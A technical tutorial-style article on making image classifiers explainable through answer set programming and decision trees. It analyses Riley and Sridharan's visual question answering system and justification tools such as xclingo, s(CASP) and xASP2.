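# Explaining image classifications from answer sets and decision-tree branches

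## Logic programs, answer sets and decision trees in image classification

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "duck" or "hen". Most classifiers are now deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums and return a score for each class, without reasons. One way to get reasons is to have a network first turn the picture into a short list of *named features*, which are properties in symbolic form, such as "the feet are webbed". A set of logical rules or a decision tree then determines the class from these features. People can read the rules and the tree's tests, so software can turn the ones that applied to a picture into a sentence such as "this is a duck because its feet are webbed".

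Whether that sentence is true of the classifier depends on how the rules work and on where they stand in relation to the network.

### Named features

Riley and Sridharan (2019), in *Integrating Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Inductive Learning With Deep Learning*, described a system of this kind and tried it on pictures of stacked blocks and traffic signs. They chose the features by hand, using knowledge of the domain, and trained a separate convolutional neural network (the usual kind for images) for each feature. They started each network small and added layers until its accuracy levelled off or passed a threshold, such as 90%. Each network outputs one value from a fixed list, and a picture's values become statements in the logic program.

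Even with a threshold of 90%, errors accumulate across detectors. If seven detectors were each right on 90% of pictures and erred independently, all seven would be right on only about 48% of them (0.9⁷). A rule that depends on several features can fail when any one of them is misdetected, and the explanation will then give that mistake as a reason.

Features can also come from inside a network trained only on class labels. A researcher looks at which pictures make one part of the network respond strongly and names that part accordingly. This name is a guess, whereas Riley and Sridharan could measure each of their detectors against labelled pictures.

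### Facts, rules and two kinds of "not"

The smallest parts of a logic program are *atoms*, such as `feathers` or `bird`. A *rule* has a head on the left of an arrow and a body on the right:

```
bird ← feathers
```

This reads "if the animal has feathers, it is a bird". A *fact* is a rule with an empty body, so its head holds without conditions. The rules and general facts about a domain make up the *knowledge base*. When the feather detector fires on a picture, the system adds the fact `feathers` to the knowledge base. Practical programs use variables, as in `bird(X) ← feathers(X)`, but the software first replaces `X` with each object, so rules without variables are enough to show how the method works.

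Rule bodies can negate conditions in two ways. *Default negation*, `not p`, holds when the program gives no ground for believing `p`. *Strong negation*, `¬p`, holds only when the program establishes that `p` is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added strong negation because logic programs until then had no direct way to deal with incomplete information. With both kinds of negation, a statement can be true, false or unknown. A *literal* is an atom or its strong negation, so `penguin` and `¬penguin` are both literals.

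*Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2026), an updated version of a 2009 tutorial, illustrates the difference between `not` and `¬` with John McCarthy's example of an agent at a railway crossing. If the rule for walking requires `not train_approaches`, the agent will walk whenever it has failed to notice a train. If the rule requires `¬train_approaches`, the agent waits until it can prove that the line is clear.

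Suppose a penguin detector gives no usable result for an image, so the system adds neither `penguin` nor `¬penguin`. A rule with `not penguin` (default negation) in its body can still apply, but a rule with `¬penguin` (strong negation) cannot. "It flies because it is not a penguin" would correctly explain a conclusion from the strong-negation rule, but it would overstate the basis for a conclusion from the default-negation rule. The accurate explanation there is "It flies because nothing shows that it is a penguin".

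### Testing for an answer set

An *answer set* of a logic program is a set of literals that satisfies every rule and contains only literals that the rules support. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) introduced the idea under the name "stable model" and described these sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" given the program as premises. Programming with answer sets is called answer set programming (ASP).

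The formal definition is a test on a guess. Take this program of three rules, the first of which is a fact:

```
(1) feathers
(2) bird ← feathers
(3) flies ← bird, not penguin
```

To check whether a set M of atoms is an answer set, we first remove every rule that contains `not a` for some `a` in M, since M contradicts that condition. We then delete the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, since M satisfies them. This gives the *reduct*, a program without default negation. Starting from the facts of the reduct, we apply its rules until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

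Let M be {feathers, bird, flies}. The atom `penguin` is not in M, so rule 3 remains and reduces to `flies ← bird`. The fact gives `feathers`, rule 2 gives `bird`, and the reduced rule 3 gives `flies`. These atoms are exactly those in M, so M is an answer set.

The guess {feathers, bird, penguin} contains `penguin`, which removes rule 3, so the reduct yields only {feathers, bird}. The guess fails because no rule has `penguin` as its head, even though it satisfies all three rules as ordinary if-then statements and no smaller set inside it does. The smaller guess {feathers, bird} also fails, because rule 3 shrinks to `flies ← bird` and the reduct yields `flies`, which is not in the guess.

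This support requirement makes answer sets useful for explanation. Each literal in an answer set is derived by a rule whose body holds, and the literals in that body are derived in the same way, so an explanation can follow the chain of rules back to the facts.

Adding a fact can also break the chain. If we add `penguin` to the program, the only answer set becomes {feathers, bird, penguin}, which no longer contains `flies`, although nobody removed a rule. Logicians call this behaviour *nonmonotonic*, so an explanation from an answer set holds only for the facts the program had at the time.

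### One answer set, several or none

Adding a fourth rule, `penguin ← bird, not flies`, to the original program makes each of the two conclusions depend on the absence of the other. The program then has two answer sets, one with `flies` and one with `penguin`. A program can also have no answer sets, and the standard example is the single rule `p ← not p`. If `p` is absent from the guess, the rule produces it. If `p` is present, the reduct is empty and nothing supports `p`.

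Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz in 1991 describing a "well-behaved" program as one with exactly one stable model. From 1999 programmers began to use multiple answer sets on purpose, to represent the different solutions of a search problem, such as the workable timetables for a school. The older expectation is more natural for a classifier, because if one answer set contains "duck" and another contains "hen", the system needs a further policy. It can accept only what holds in every answer set (*cautious* reasoning) or whatever holds in at least one (*brave* reasoning). Under brave reasoning, an explanation drawn from the "duck" set would be correct about that set but would omit that the same rules also allow "hen".

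A simple check rules out most of this trouble. It draws an arrow from the head of each rule to every atom in its body, and marks the arrow if the atom stands under `not`. A program is *stratified* if no loop of arrows contains a marked one. Its atoms then fall into levels, and the software can settle everything under `not` at a lower level before a higher rule needs it. In the three-rule program, `penguin` belongs below `flies`. The software works upwards without guessing and ends with exactly one answer set. The primer by Eiter and colleagues reports that deciding whether a variable-free program has any answer set is NP-complete in general (no known method is fast in every case), but takes only linear time for stratified programs.

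A stratified program is guaranteed to have exactly one answer set only if every rule head is a single atom and the program has no strong negation. If one rule concludes `edible` and another `¬edible`, an image that satisfies both bodies leaves the program with no answer set, even if the program never uses `not`, because an answer set cannot contain a literal and its opposite. A stratified program with strong negation therefore has at most one answer set. Rules with alternatives in the head, such as "male or female", can produce several answer sets.

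A program does not have to be stratified to have exactly one answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz gave the example of a two-player game in which a position is winning if some legal move leads from it to a position that is not winning. This rule refers to itself through negation, so the program is not stratified. If the only legal move is from position 1 to position 2, the program has one answer set, in which position 1 is winning. Adding a move from 2 to 1 gives it two answer sets, with a different winning position in each. An unstratified knowledge base can therefore have a single answer set with one set of facts but not with another, which is awkward when every new image brings new facts.

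### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a picture through a series of tests. Each inner node tests one feature, and the lines below it stand for that feature's possible values. A node without a test is a *leaf*, and it carries a class. A picture's *branch* is the sequence of tests from the top node, the *root*, to the leaf it reaches.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, require that in a well-formed tree every possible combination of feature values follows exactly one branch, and every branch has at least one combination that follows it. They note that some published tools produce trees with branches that no input can follow. Once a picture meets all the conditions on a branch, its class no longer depends on the other features, so the branch is a sufficient reason for the class, though it may contain conditions that the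 class does not need. Each branch can easily be rewritten as a rule with the conditions in the body and the class in the head. For a picture with a complete list of feature values, the resulting program has one answer set, which contains one class.

Learning algorithms build decision trees from labelled examples. Finding the smallest possible tree is NP-hard, so the usual algorithms choose the best next test at each node instead. A common measure for this choice is *Gini impurity*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions at a node. It is 0 when all examples belong to one class and grows as the classes become more evenly mixed.

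A set of ten photographs, five of ducks and five of hens, has impurity 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If the detector finds webbed feet in four photographs, all of ducks, that group has impurity 0. The other six photographs show five hens and one duck with its feet under water, so their impurity is 1 − ((1/6)² + (5/6)²), or about 0.28. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17, a drop of 0.33. A split on brown plumage might put three ducks and two hens on one side and two ducks and three hens on the other. Each side would then have impurity 0.48, and because this is a drop of only 0.02, the learning program picks webbed feet.

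Riley and Sridharan used the Gini measure but equated the gain from a split with a reduction in entropy. Entropy is a different measure, based on logarithms of the class shares, though the two often pick the same split. Their program keeps splitting until no feature brings a significant gain, then makes the node a leaf labelled with the majority class of its examples. It also prunes the tree to avoid overfitting the training data.

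In the duck example, the leaf for "no webbed feet" carries the class "hen" and the proportion 5/6, or 83%, because five of the six past examples at that leaf were hens. This proportion does not by itself show that a new picture at the leaf has an 83% probability of being a hen. Six examples are very few, new pictures may come from a different mixture of ducks and hens, and a tree tends to fit the examples it was built from better than new ones. One leaf in Riley and Sridharan's tree shows 94%. Their tree learns only from pictures that the logic program could not classify, so the 94% is a proportion of those pictures at that leaf and does not directly measure accuracy on pictures in general.

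### Where the rules stand in relation to the network

The same branch or chain of rules can support very different claims, depending on what produced the label.

In Riley and Sridharan's system, networks extract features from the image, and a logic program tries to classify the image from those features. If the program has no answer, a decision tree classifies it instead. An explanation that traces the rules or the tree therefore shows how the system actually got from features to class, but not how the networks got from pixels to features.

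Developers can also replace the last layers of a network with rules or a decision tree. The early layers of an image network respond to patterns in parts of the picture, and the last layers combine those responses into class scores. A developer keeps the early layers and fits rules or a tree to their responses, with a name for each response. The result is a new classifier whose labels come from the rules or tree. Its labels may differ from the original network's on some pictures, and the rules or tree are at best an approximation of the original network.

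Finally, some rules and trees *imitate a network that still makes the decisions*. Such a simpler model is called a *surrogate*. Riley and Sridharan mention a framework by Ribeiro and colleagues that builds a readable model to capture the essence of any trained classifier. Removing a surrogate's rules would not change any label, and the rules primarily describe the surrogate itself.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and scope

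*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same class as the model it imitates. A surrogate that agrees with its network on 930 of 1,000 test pictures has a fidelity of 93%. Accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly. If the network is right on 90% of the pictures and the surrogate is right on all of them, the surrogate's fidelity is only 90%, and it would have to copy the network's mistakes to raise it. When rules replace a network's last layers, fidelity also measures how closely the new classifier matches the old one.

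An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. A surrogate can have high fidelity without giving faithful explanations. If every duck in the test pictures is on water and every hen is on grass, a network could sort them by background alone while a surrogate sorts them by webbed feet. Their labels would agree on every picture, giving a fidelity of 100%, but "duck, because of its webbed feet" would be a false explanation of the network's decision. A photograph of a duck on a lawn would expose the difference, but only if someone thought to include it in the test. When the rules themselves produce the classification, there is no such gap between surrogate and network, but the features may still be misnamed or the rules carelessly translated into words.

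Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as the class of one photograph, while a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) applies this distinction to logic programs. An explanation of why a given answer set contains a certain literal is local, and an explanation of how the program behaves in general, independent of any particular answer set, is global. For a decision tree, the branch that a photograph follows is the local explanation, and the whole tree is the global one if it is small enough to read. The branch carries some general information, since any other picture whose feature values meet the same conditions gets the same class. But it doesn't show the other branches that lead to "duck" or how often the tree is wrong.

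## Turning a knowledge base's answer set into a sentence

Riley and Sridharan built their system to answer questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering. A user supplies a picture and asks, for example, "what is making this structure stable?" The system classifies the picture and then composes a reply from the answer set that contains the class. *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (Riley and Sridharan, 2018) presented the first version. Riley's master's thesis, *The advantages of non-monotonic logic in modular architectures* (2019), gave more detail on the wording, and the journal paper with the main experiments followed in December 2019. The rules and templates changed slightly each time, and some of the changes affect the content of an explanation.

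### From picture to facts

The system works on two kinds of picture. For the first, a physics simulator produced 2,500 images of block towers. Four networks identify the number of blocks in each image (up to five), whether the tower leans, whether its base is wide or narrow, and whether any block is *displaced*, meaning too far to one side to balance on the block below.

The second kind is traffic signs, with about 7,000 photographs of 62 Belgian signs. Seven networks identify the main symbol (39 possible values), a secondary symbol (10 values), the shape, the main colour, the border colour, any background image, and whether a cross runs over the sign.

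For a tower named `s`, the networks might give the program these facts:

```
num_blocks(s,5)
base(s,narrow)
¬structure_type(s,lean)
¬block_displaced(s)
```

The logic program then works only with these literals. Five possible block counts and three yes-or-no features allow 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations, so the 2,500 images share at most 40 descriptions. Two towers can have the same four literals even when a small shift of one block makes only one of them topple. The rules must then give both towers the same class and explanation.

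### The rules

The designer writes rules that lead from the literals to a class. Riley and Sridharan print two for the towers:

```
¬stable(S) ← block_displaced(S)
stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,2), ¬structure_type(S,lean)
```

A tower with a displaced block is unstable, and a tower of two blocks that does not lean is stable. They also print two rules for signs:

```
sign_type(TS,no_parking) ← primary_color(TS,blue), primary_symbol(TS,blank),
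                           cross(TS), shape(TS,circle)
sign_type(TS,stop) ← primary_color(TS,red), primary_symbol(TS,stoptext),
                     shape(TS,octagon)
```

The 2018 version of the no-parking rule required only that the sign be blue and its symbol blank. The 2018 and 2019 versions give the same label to a blue, blank, round sign with a cross. However, the explanation "No parking, because it is blue and blank" would be faithful only to the 2018 version, since it leaves out two conditions that the 2019 version requires.

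Riley describes a method for finding such rules, which also explains why they may be so short. The designer chooses a target accuracy, and a script checks how well each single feature value predicts each class on the training pictures. If a value reaches the target, it becomes a rule. If none does, the designer tries pairs of values, then longer combinations, and finally deletes any rule that only adds conditions to a shorter one. A rule found this way contains whatever separates the classes in the training pictures. "Blue and blank" is enough as long as no other sign in the collection is blue and blank, and a new type of sign could make the rule wrong. An explanation based on the rule therefore states what the program checked, which may be much less than what defines a no-parking sign in traffic law.

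When the rules are ready, a script translates them into CR-Prolog, a variant of ASP with extra rules that a solver may use only if the program would otherwise be inconsistent. The SPARC solver then computes the answer sets.

### From answer set to reply

The software also has to translate the user's question into a logical statement. It parses the question with a fixed vocabulary and matches it against question templates, so "what is making this structure stable?" becomes `stable(S)`. It then searches the answer set for literals that the vocabulary and templates mark as relevant to this type of question, and inserts them into an answer template.

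Riley shows a simpler variant in which questions and answers have numbers:

```
answer(101) ← class(50), question(1)
```

One rule gives answer 101, "parking available here", when the class is 50 (a parking sign) and the question is 1 ("what is the sign's message?"). The designer writes a rule like this for each combination of class and question, and adds features to the rule's body where the answer depends on them. The solver selects from finished sentences, 50 for towers and 157 for signs.

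This is enough for questions about a sign's message, because the message depends only on the class. In a 2018 example, the networks detected an inverted white triangle with a red border and a blank symbol. The system used the rules to infer that it was a yield sign and replied "please yield to cross traffic".

Questions about reasons are harder, and Riley and Sridharan added rules to help with them. One infers that a tower has too many blocks:

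```
many_blocks(S) ← unstable(S), ¬base(S,narrow),
                 ¬struc_type(S,lean), ¬block_displaced(S)
```

If an unstable tower has no narrow base, no lean and no displaced block, the program attributes the instability to the number of blocks by elimination. The rule doesn't check that number, so it would give the same explanation for an unstable tower of three blocks as for one of five. Its conditions include the verdict that the tower is unstable, so it can apply only after another rule has produced that verdict. The full program for one of the experiments had eight rules about stability. If the rule that produced the verdict mentions the block count, "too many blocks" agrees with the program's actual reason. Otherwise the reply is a guess about the physical cause, and the paper describes the instability only as "potentially" due to the number of blocks.

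The 2018 version of this rule omits the negation from the last condition, although the accompanying text says that no block is displaced. Taken literally, the rule would give the number of blocks as the cause only for towers that do have a displaced block.

### A stable tower with five blocks

The first worked example in the 2019 paper is a tower with the four literals listed earlier. The system answers "no" when asked whether the structure is unstable. When asked what makes it stable, the system replies that the structure has "five blocks and a narrow base", is standing straight, and has no significant lean.

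Every part of this reply describes the tower correctly, but it is a puzzling answer to "what is making this structure stable?" Elsewhere the system treats a large number of blocks as a cause of instability, and the `many_blocks` rule can attribute instability to another cause only after ruling out a narrow base. A reader who took the reply literally would conclude that being tall and having a narrow base make a tower stable.

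Riley has an example with the same four feature values and a more informative explanation. It comes in three paragraphs, which give the detected features, the part of the system that classified the picture, and the conditions for the class. The conditions for "stable" are that the structure is standing straight and that all of the blocks are in place. They correspond to a rule like this one:

```
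stable(S) ← ¬structure_type(S,lean), ¬block_displaced(S)
```

Under this rule, the tower would still be stable with three blocks or a wide base. The rule would no longer support `stable` if the tower leaned or had a displaced block. If the program behind the 2019 example used the same rule, two of the four items in its reply were irrelevant to the verdict.

The reply also obscures one of the two conditions that did matter. The paper explains "no significant lean" as meaning that all blocks are in place, which is the result from the detector for displaced blocks. But "standing straight" and "no significant lean" sound like the same statement made twice, and the reply never clearly states that the blocks are well placed.

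The system cannot avoid this if it uses only the answer set. An answer set contains `stable(s)` and the four features, but it doesn't record which features the solver used to derive `stable(s)`. The vocabulary defines what is relevant for a type of question, so the system selects the same kinds of literal for every stable tower. To find the literals that supported a particular verdict, the software has to go back to the rules, as justification tools do.

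Some of the group's other templates do give reasons. Riley also describes a simulated robot that delivers messages in an office and answers questions about the rooms it has visited. One of its rules says that a room is messy if it contains an object that belongs elsewhere. When asked about Sally's office, the robot replied that the room was messy because a chair and a cup there belonged in the kitchen. The chair and the cup are the objects that satisfied the body of the rule.

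The robot had missed a plate on Sally's desk because the plate was too flat for it to see. This did not change the verdict, since the chair and the cup were enough to support it. But the program also has the rule `tidy(L) ← not mess(L)`, which uses default negation. If the plate had been the only stray object, the robot would have called the room tidy, and the accurate reason would have been "I detected nothing out of place".

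### Missing and contradictory verdicts

Sometimes no rule applies and the answer set contains no class. Riley attributes this to either a gap in the rules or a detector error that produces an unexpected combination of features. In the 2018 paper, no rule applied to a tower of three blocks that had a wide base, stood straight and had every block in place. The printed rule for stable towers covers only two blocks.

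A decision tree classified the tower as stable, and a recurrent neural network trained on example answers chose the reply. The reply gave the small number of blocks, the wide base and the good balance as reasons. It reads like a reply built from an answer set, although no rule produced it. According to Riley and Sridharan, about 10 to 20% of the training examples went to this network on average, so a user needs to know whether an explanation came from an answer set or from the network.

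The rules can also reach contradictory conclusions. Because separate networks detect lean and displacement, a tower of two blocks can be classified as not leaning but having a displaced block. Both printed tower rules then apply, one concluding `stable(s)` and the other `¬stable(s)`, and the program has no answer set unless the designer has provided a consistency-restoring rule for the case.

In the 2018 version, the rules conclude `stable` and `unstable` as two separate atoms, which the solver treats as unrelated, so the answer set for the same tower can contain both. The system could then find reasons for either verdict, depending on the question. Riley's thesis also uses two separate atoms, and one of its printed answer rules can apply only when an answer set contains both. That rule gives "it has a small number of blocks" as the reason for stability. Its conditions include that the tower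 is stable and has a displaced block, but another rule makes every tower with a displaced block unstable.

Both early versions guard against contradictory answers to the same question. The thesis does this with a constraint, a rule that discards any answer set containing a forbidden combination. This prevents the system from printing contradictions, but the designer still has to find out which rule or detector was wrong.

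### Names that do not match

A solver treats two names as unrelated even if they differ by only one letter. The stop-sign rule requires the shape `octagon`, but the paper's list of shapes contains only circle, triangle, square, hexagon, rectangle, wide rectangle, diamond and inverted triangle. If the shape network is limited to this list, it can't output `octagon` and the rule never applies. Another rule or the decision tree would then have to classify every stop sign. The rule also uses the name `stoptext` for the symbol, while the paper's examples of symbols include `stop`.

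The tower rules have similar problems. The rule for stable towers uses `structure_type`, while the `many_blocks` rule uses `struc_type`. The classification rules conclude `¬stable(S)`, but `many_blocks` requires `unstable(S)`, so the knowledge base needs another rule to connect the two.

These may all be errors in the paper that were not in the running program. SPARC's declared types make such errors easier to catch. They are still worth checking for in any system of this kind, because a rule that never applies produces no error message at run time. The only symptom is that some pictures get their class and explanation from another part of the system.

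### Experiments and scoring

Riley and Sridharan compared their system with a baseline made only of neural networks, in which convolutional networks extracted and classified the features and a recurrent network answered the questions. They used eight types of question about towers and 248 types about signs. They varied the number of training pictures and repeated the comparison 50 times with randomly chosen training sets.

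The baseline classified towers at least as accurately as the system with rules, even with few training pictures, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The paper attributes this to nearly identical towers with different labels, which rules about four coarse features cannot tell apart. The system with rules classified signs more accurately than the baseline when training pictures were few, and it was never less accurate. Riley, using about 5,000 sign photographs and 30 repetitions, also found the baseline more accurate at classifying towers.

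In another test, the system skipped the rules and used the decision tree if any network gave its preferred feature value a low probability (below 50% in the thesis). This made no significant difference to accuracy, and the authors suspect that the detected features were mostly good enough already. It might still be useful for an explanation to mention a network's low confidence, but the experiment did not examine this.

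The system's clearest advantage was in answering questions, where it did significantly better than the baseline on both towers and signs. However, in the 2018 and 2019 papers, an answer counted as correct if it mentioned all the image attributes relevant to the question (in 2018, to the classification). The lead author decided which attributes were relevant.

This measures how completely an answer covers a list of attributes. A reply about the five-block tower that lists all four features passes no matter which of them the judge considers relevant. A reply that mentions only that the tower stands straight and its blocks are in place, the conditions the thesis gives for the verdict, fails if the judge also considers the number of blocks or the width of the base relevant. The more faithful reply can therefore get the lower score, and a reply loses nothing by including attributes that played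 no part in the verdict.

The scoring also favours the system with rules, because its templates follow the designer's idea of a complete answer and one of the designers judged the answers. The baseline had to learn the same pattern from examples. Its lower score shows that it was worse at producing such answers, but not that its explanations were less faithful. A second, independent judge would at least have shown how much the scores depended on one person's view of relevance.

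In 2020, a two-page summary by Riley and Sridharan repeated the main claims without new experiments. It describes answers to explanatory questions as "relational descriptions of the related decisions and beliefs" in terms of objects, attributes and actions. The list of features for the five-block tower fits this description because an answer doesn't have to explain how the decision followed from the beliefs.

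### Learned rules

Writing rules by hand takes time, and the 2019 system can learn some from data. It collects the training pictures that its rules fail to classify correctly and builds a decision tree from them. A branch becomes a candidate rule if its leaf has enough pictures (for instance, 10% of the training examples) and they all have the same class. The system merges candidates that differ only in an unnecessary condition. It then tests each candidate on randomly chosen training pictures that meet its conditions, and rejects the candidate if it misclassifies any of them.

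To test this method, Riley and Sridharan removed either four of the eight tower rules or a quarter of the sign rules and let the system learn replacements. Over 30 repetitions, the learned rules significantly improved both classification and question answering compared with the incomplete program.

The published examples of learned rules contradict each other. According to the paper, a tower of three blocks is unstable if it leans, whatever its base. According to Riley, such a tower is stable if its base is not narrow, whether or not it leans. A leaning tower on a wide base is therefore unstable under the first rule and stable under the second. One rule may be a misprint. If both are genuine, the same method learned conflicting rules in different runs, and either run could have produced a confidently worded sentence that gave a reason.

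### Rules written by language models

More recent work uses large language models to write the rules. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, start with a working system whose ASP program cannot yet handle some new type of question. They prompt a language model to extend the program, giving it a few example questions with correct answers. If the new rules fail, they send the ASP solver's feedback to the model so that it can repair them. They also rerun earlier examples to check that the new rules have not broken anything, and at the end they try to remove redundant rules.

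The experiments used three collections of questions about images. GQA has real photographs, CLEVR has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and CLEGR-V has pictures of graphs that resemble metro maps. The complete programs have 60, 72 and 56 rules respectively. For GQA, the researchers deleted parts of a program known to work and asked a language model to fill the gaps. They report that a few examples were enough to obtain correct rules. Stronger models benefited from additional prompting techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, but some of these techniques made smaller models perform worse.

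The vision components of these systems have also changed since 2019. The GQA system uses CLIP and OWL-ViT, two large pretrained vision models, without training them further. Riley and Sridharan found that rules help when training pictures are scarce, but they compared against networks trained only on those pictures, so the finding may not hold for systems with pretrained models.

These programs answer a question in numbered steps, which makes their answer sets more useful for explanation than a plain list of features. Eiter and colleagues print three facts about a CLEVR scene (shown here without the position coordinates):

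```
obj(0,rubber,green,cube,small)
obj(1,metal,blue,cylinder,small)
obj(2,rubber,green,cube,small)
```

For the question "Is there a small green cube in the scene?", the program first takes all objects, then keeps the small ones, then the green ones, then the cubes. The rule for the green objects is:

```
state(T+1,ID) ← filter_green(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,green)
```

The rule that filters for green keeps an object if it passed the earlier steps and is green. Objects 0, 1 and 2 are all small, but object 1 drops out because it is blue. The answer set records which objects pass each step, so a template could produce "yes, because objects 0 and 2 are small, green and cubes".

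However, the printed version of this question also contains a `unique` step before the check that an object exists. A constraint in the program rejects every answer set in which more than one object reaches this step. If the program runs the printed question on the three printed objects, it finds two small green cubes and therefore has no answer set, although the obvious answer is "yes". The printed question and objects may not be meant to go together, but the case shows that a single misplaced step can leave a system without an answer.

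A language model could introduce a subtler error by writing the rule for green objects with a test for rubber instead of green. In the three-object scene, both green objects are rubber and the blue one is metal, so the faulty rule would still keep the right objects and give the right answer. Checks based on example answers would accept the rule until an example included a green metal object or a rubber object of another colour. A template that turns `filter_green` into "the green ones" would also describe a test that the program never performed. The mistake is obvious to anyone who reads the rule, and a person can check all 56 to 72 rules in a program.

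## Finding which rules gave the class label, and why not another

When someone asked what made a five-block tower stable, Riley and Sridharan's system could only list the tower's features, because an answer set does not record which rules produced its literals. To find which features led to the label, software has to reconstruct the label's *justification*, the chain of rules and facts that puts a literal in an answer set.

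### Derivation and guarantee

Suppose the detectors report a tower of two blocks with a wide base, no lean and no displaced block. The knowledge base has two rules about stability and a constraint:

```
(r1) stable ← two_blocks, no_lean
(r2) unstable ← displaced
(r3) ← stable, unstable

(f1) two_blocks
(f2) no_lean
(f3) wide_base
(f4) none_displaced
```

The constraint r3 rejects any answer set that contains both `stable` and `unstable`, so `unstable` works like the strong negation `¬stable`. Writing everything as plain atoms makes the tools below easier to compare.

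The program has one answer set, which contains the four features and `stable`. Only r1 can produce `stable`, and its body needs only f1 and f2. The other two features are in the answer set, but the program did not use them to derive the label. "Stable, because it has two blocks and does not lean" is therefore a faithful explanation.

A two-block tower without a lean, as described in that sentence, does not always get the label "stable". Suppose the detectors find a displaced block, so that `displaced` replaces f4. The two features in the explanation still hold, and r1 still produces `stable`. But r2 now also produces `unstable`, and r3 forbids the combination, so no answer set remains and the tower gets no label.

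The features in a derivation are enough to make a rule apply, but the class may still depend on other features. Here it takes three features to guarantee the class regardless of the others: two blocks, no lean and no displaced block. Finding them requires checking every rule that could interfere, including rules that did not apply to this picture. In a program without constraints or negation, the features in a derivation always guarantee the class, because extra facts can only add conclusions.

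### Repairing the rule with default negation

The designer can prevent the clash by making the first rule give way to evidence of instability:

```
(r1) stable ← two_blocks, no_lean, not unstable
```

The original tower has the same answer set as before. For the tower with a displaced block, r2 produces `unstable`, r1 no longer applies, and the label is "unstable".

The justification of `stable` now consists of two blocks, no lean, and the absence of `unstable`. `unstable` is absent because only r2 could derive it, and r2 needs `displaced`, which nothing in the program derives. The justification still doesn't use the fact `none_displaced`. If the displacement detector returned no result, the program would have neither `displaced` nor `none_displaced` and would still derive `stable`.

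The accurate explanation is therefore "stable, because it has two blocks, does not lean, and nothing shows that it is unstable". The program did not check that every block is in place. A designer who wants to give that stronger reason can replace `not unstable` with `none_displaced` in the body of r1. The three features in the derivation then also guarantee the class, but the program gives no verdict on a tower when the displacement detector returns no result.

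### Support graphs

*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) defines the explanations that the tool xclingo computes. Every rule and fact has a label, such as r1. A rule *supports* an atom if the atom is in the rule's head and the answer set satisfies the rule's body.

A *support graph* has one node for each atom in the answer set. Each atom carries the label of one rule that supports it, and an arrow leads to it from each atom that the rule's body requires to be true. Conditions with `not` add no arrows. No label may appear twice, so a rule with alternatives in its head can account for only one of them. A support graph counts as an explanation only if its arrows form no loop, which prevents two atoms from justifying each other.

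One can build such a graph from the reduct of the program. Start with no atoms, pick a rule whose body already holds but whose head does not, add an atom from its head that belongs to the answer set, and draw the arrows. For the repaired tower program, the four facts come first and r1 then adds `stable`. The part of the graph that leads to the verdict is:

```
f1: two_blocks ──┐
                 ├──> r1: stable
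f2: no_lean ─────┘
```

The atoms `wide_base` and `none_displaced` are also in the full graph, but no arrows connect them to `stable`.

xclingo computes these graphs with a second logic program, which takes the atoms of the answer set as input and chooses which supporting rule "fires" for each one. Constraints ensure that every atom has exactly one fired rule and that no rule fires for two atoms. Cabalar and Muñiz proved that the answer sets of this second program correspond one-to-one with the explanations of the original answer set, so a user can ask the solver for one, several or all of them.

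The original r1 and the repaired r1 lead to the same graph, because the graph leaves out `not unstable`. Cabalar and Muñiz defend this choice with the example of a light that comes on when someone flips the switch and nothing is abnormal. A blown fuse, a broken bulb, or a blackout without a generator would count as abnormal. In their graph, the switch is the only reason for the light. An explanation that covered absences would also have to include the fuse not having blown and the bulb not having broken, and it would get longer with every other way a bulb could break.

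Leaving absences out of an explanation makes sense when there are many exceptions and each is unlikely. But an image classifier may have only a few exceptions, and each depends on a detector that can miss something. If the displacement detector misses a block, the graph for `stable` doesn't show that the label depended on that detector finding nothing.

### Goal-directed justification trees

The tool s(CASP) works backwards from a query. For the query `stable`, it looks for a rule with that head and tries to establish each condition in the body, which can lead it to further rules. For a condition with `not`, it must show that the atom cannot be derived. The steps of a successful search form a tree, so finding the answer also produces its justification.

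The 2026 survey by Eiter and colleagues prints the output for a small program about a donkey. In the same format, the justification for the repaired tower would be:

```
'stable' holds, because
    'two_blocks' holds, and
    'no_lean' holds, and
    there is no evidence that 'unstable' holds, because
        there is no evidence that 'displaced' holds
```

This includes the third part of the justification, which the support graph omits. It also words the absence correctly, as a lack of evidence.

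Most explanation tools first replace the variables in a program with all possible objects. s(CASP) keeps the variables in the rules, which can make explanations shorter, and it also justifies the objects it substitutes for those variables. If the rules concern `stable(S)`, a user can ask which `S` is stable, and the justification tree shows how the search arrived at a particular tower.

### Minimal assumption sets

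xASP2 starts from a finished answer set, like xclingo, but it keeps track of absent atoms. It first computes the program's *well-founded model*, which marks each atom as true, false or undecided. Atoms marked true are in every answer set, and atoms marked false are in none. The tool then searches for a minimal set of further atoms that it must assume false in order to derive the answer set from the facts and rules. Finally, it draws a graph from the atom in question down to its grounds. Each end point is a fact, an atom that is false in the well-founded model, or an assumption.

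In the repaired tower program, nothing can produce `displaced`, so `displaced` is false and `unstable` is false too. Then r1 makes `stable` true. The well-founded model has decided every atom, so the minimal assumption set is empty and the graph is:

```
stable (by r1)
├── two_blocks    fact
├── no_lean       fact
└── unstable      false in the well-founded model
```

An assumption appears when the rules leave a choice open. Suppose a cautious designer adds a rule that treats a two-block tower as unstable unless the program can establish that it is stable:

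```
(r4) unstable ← two_blocks, not stable
```

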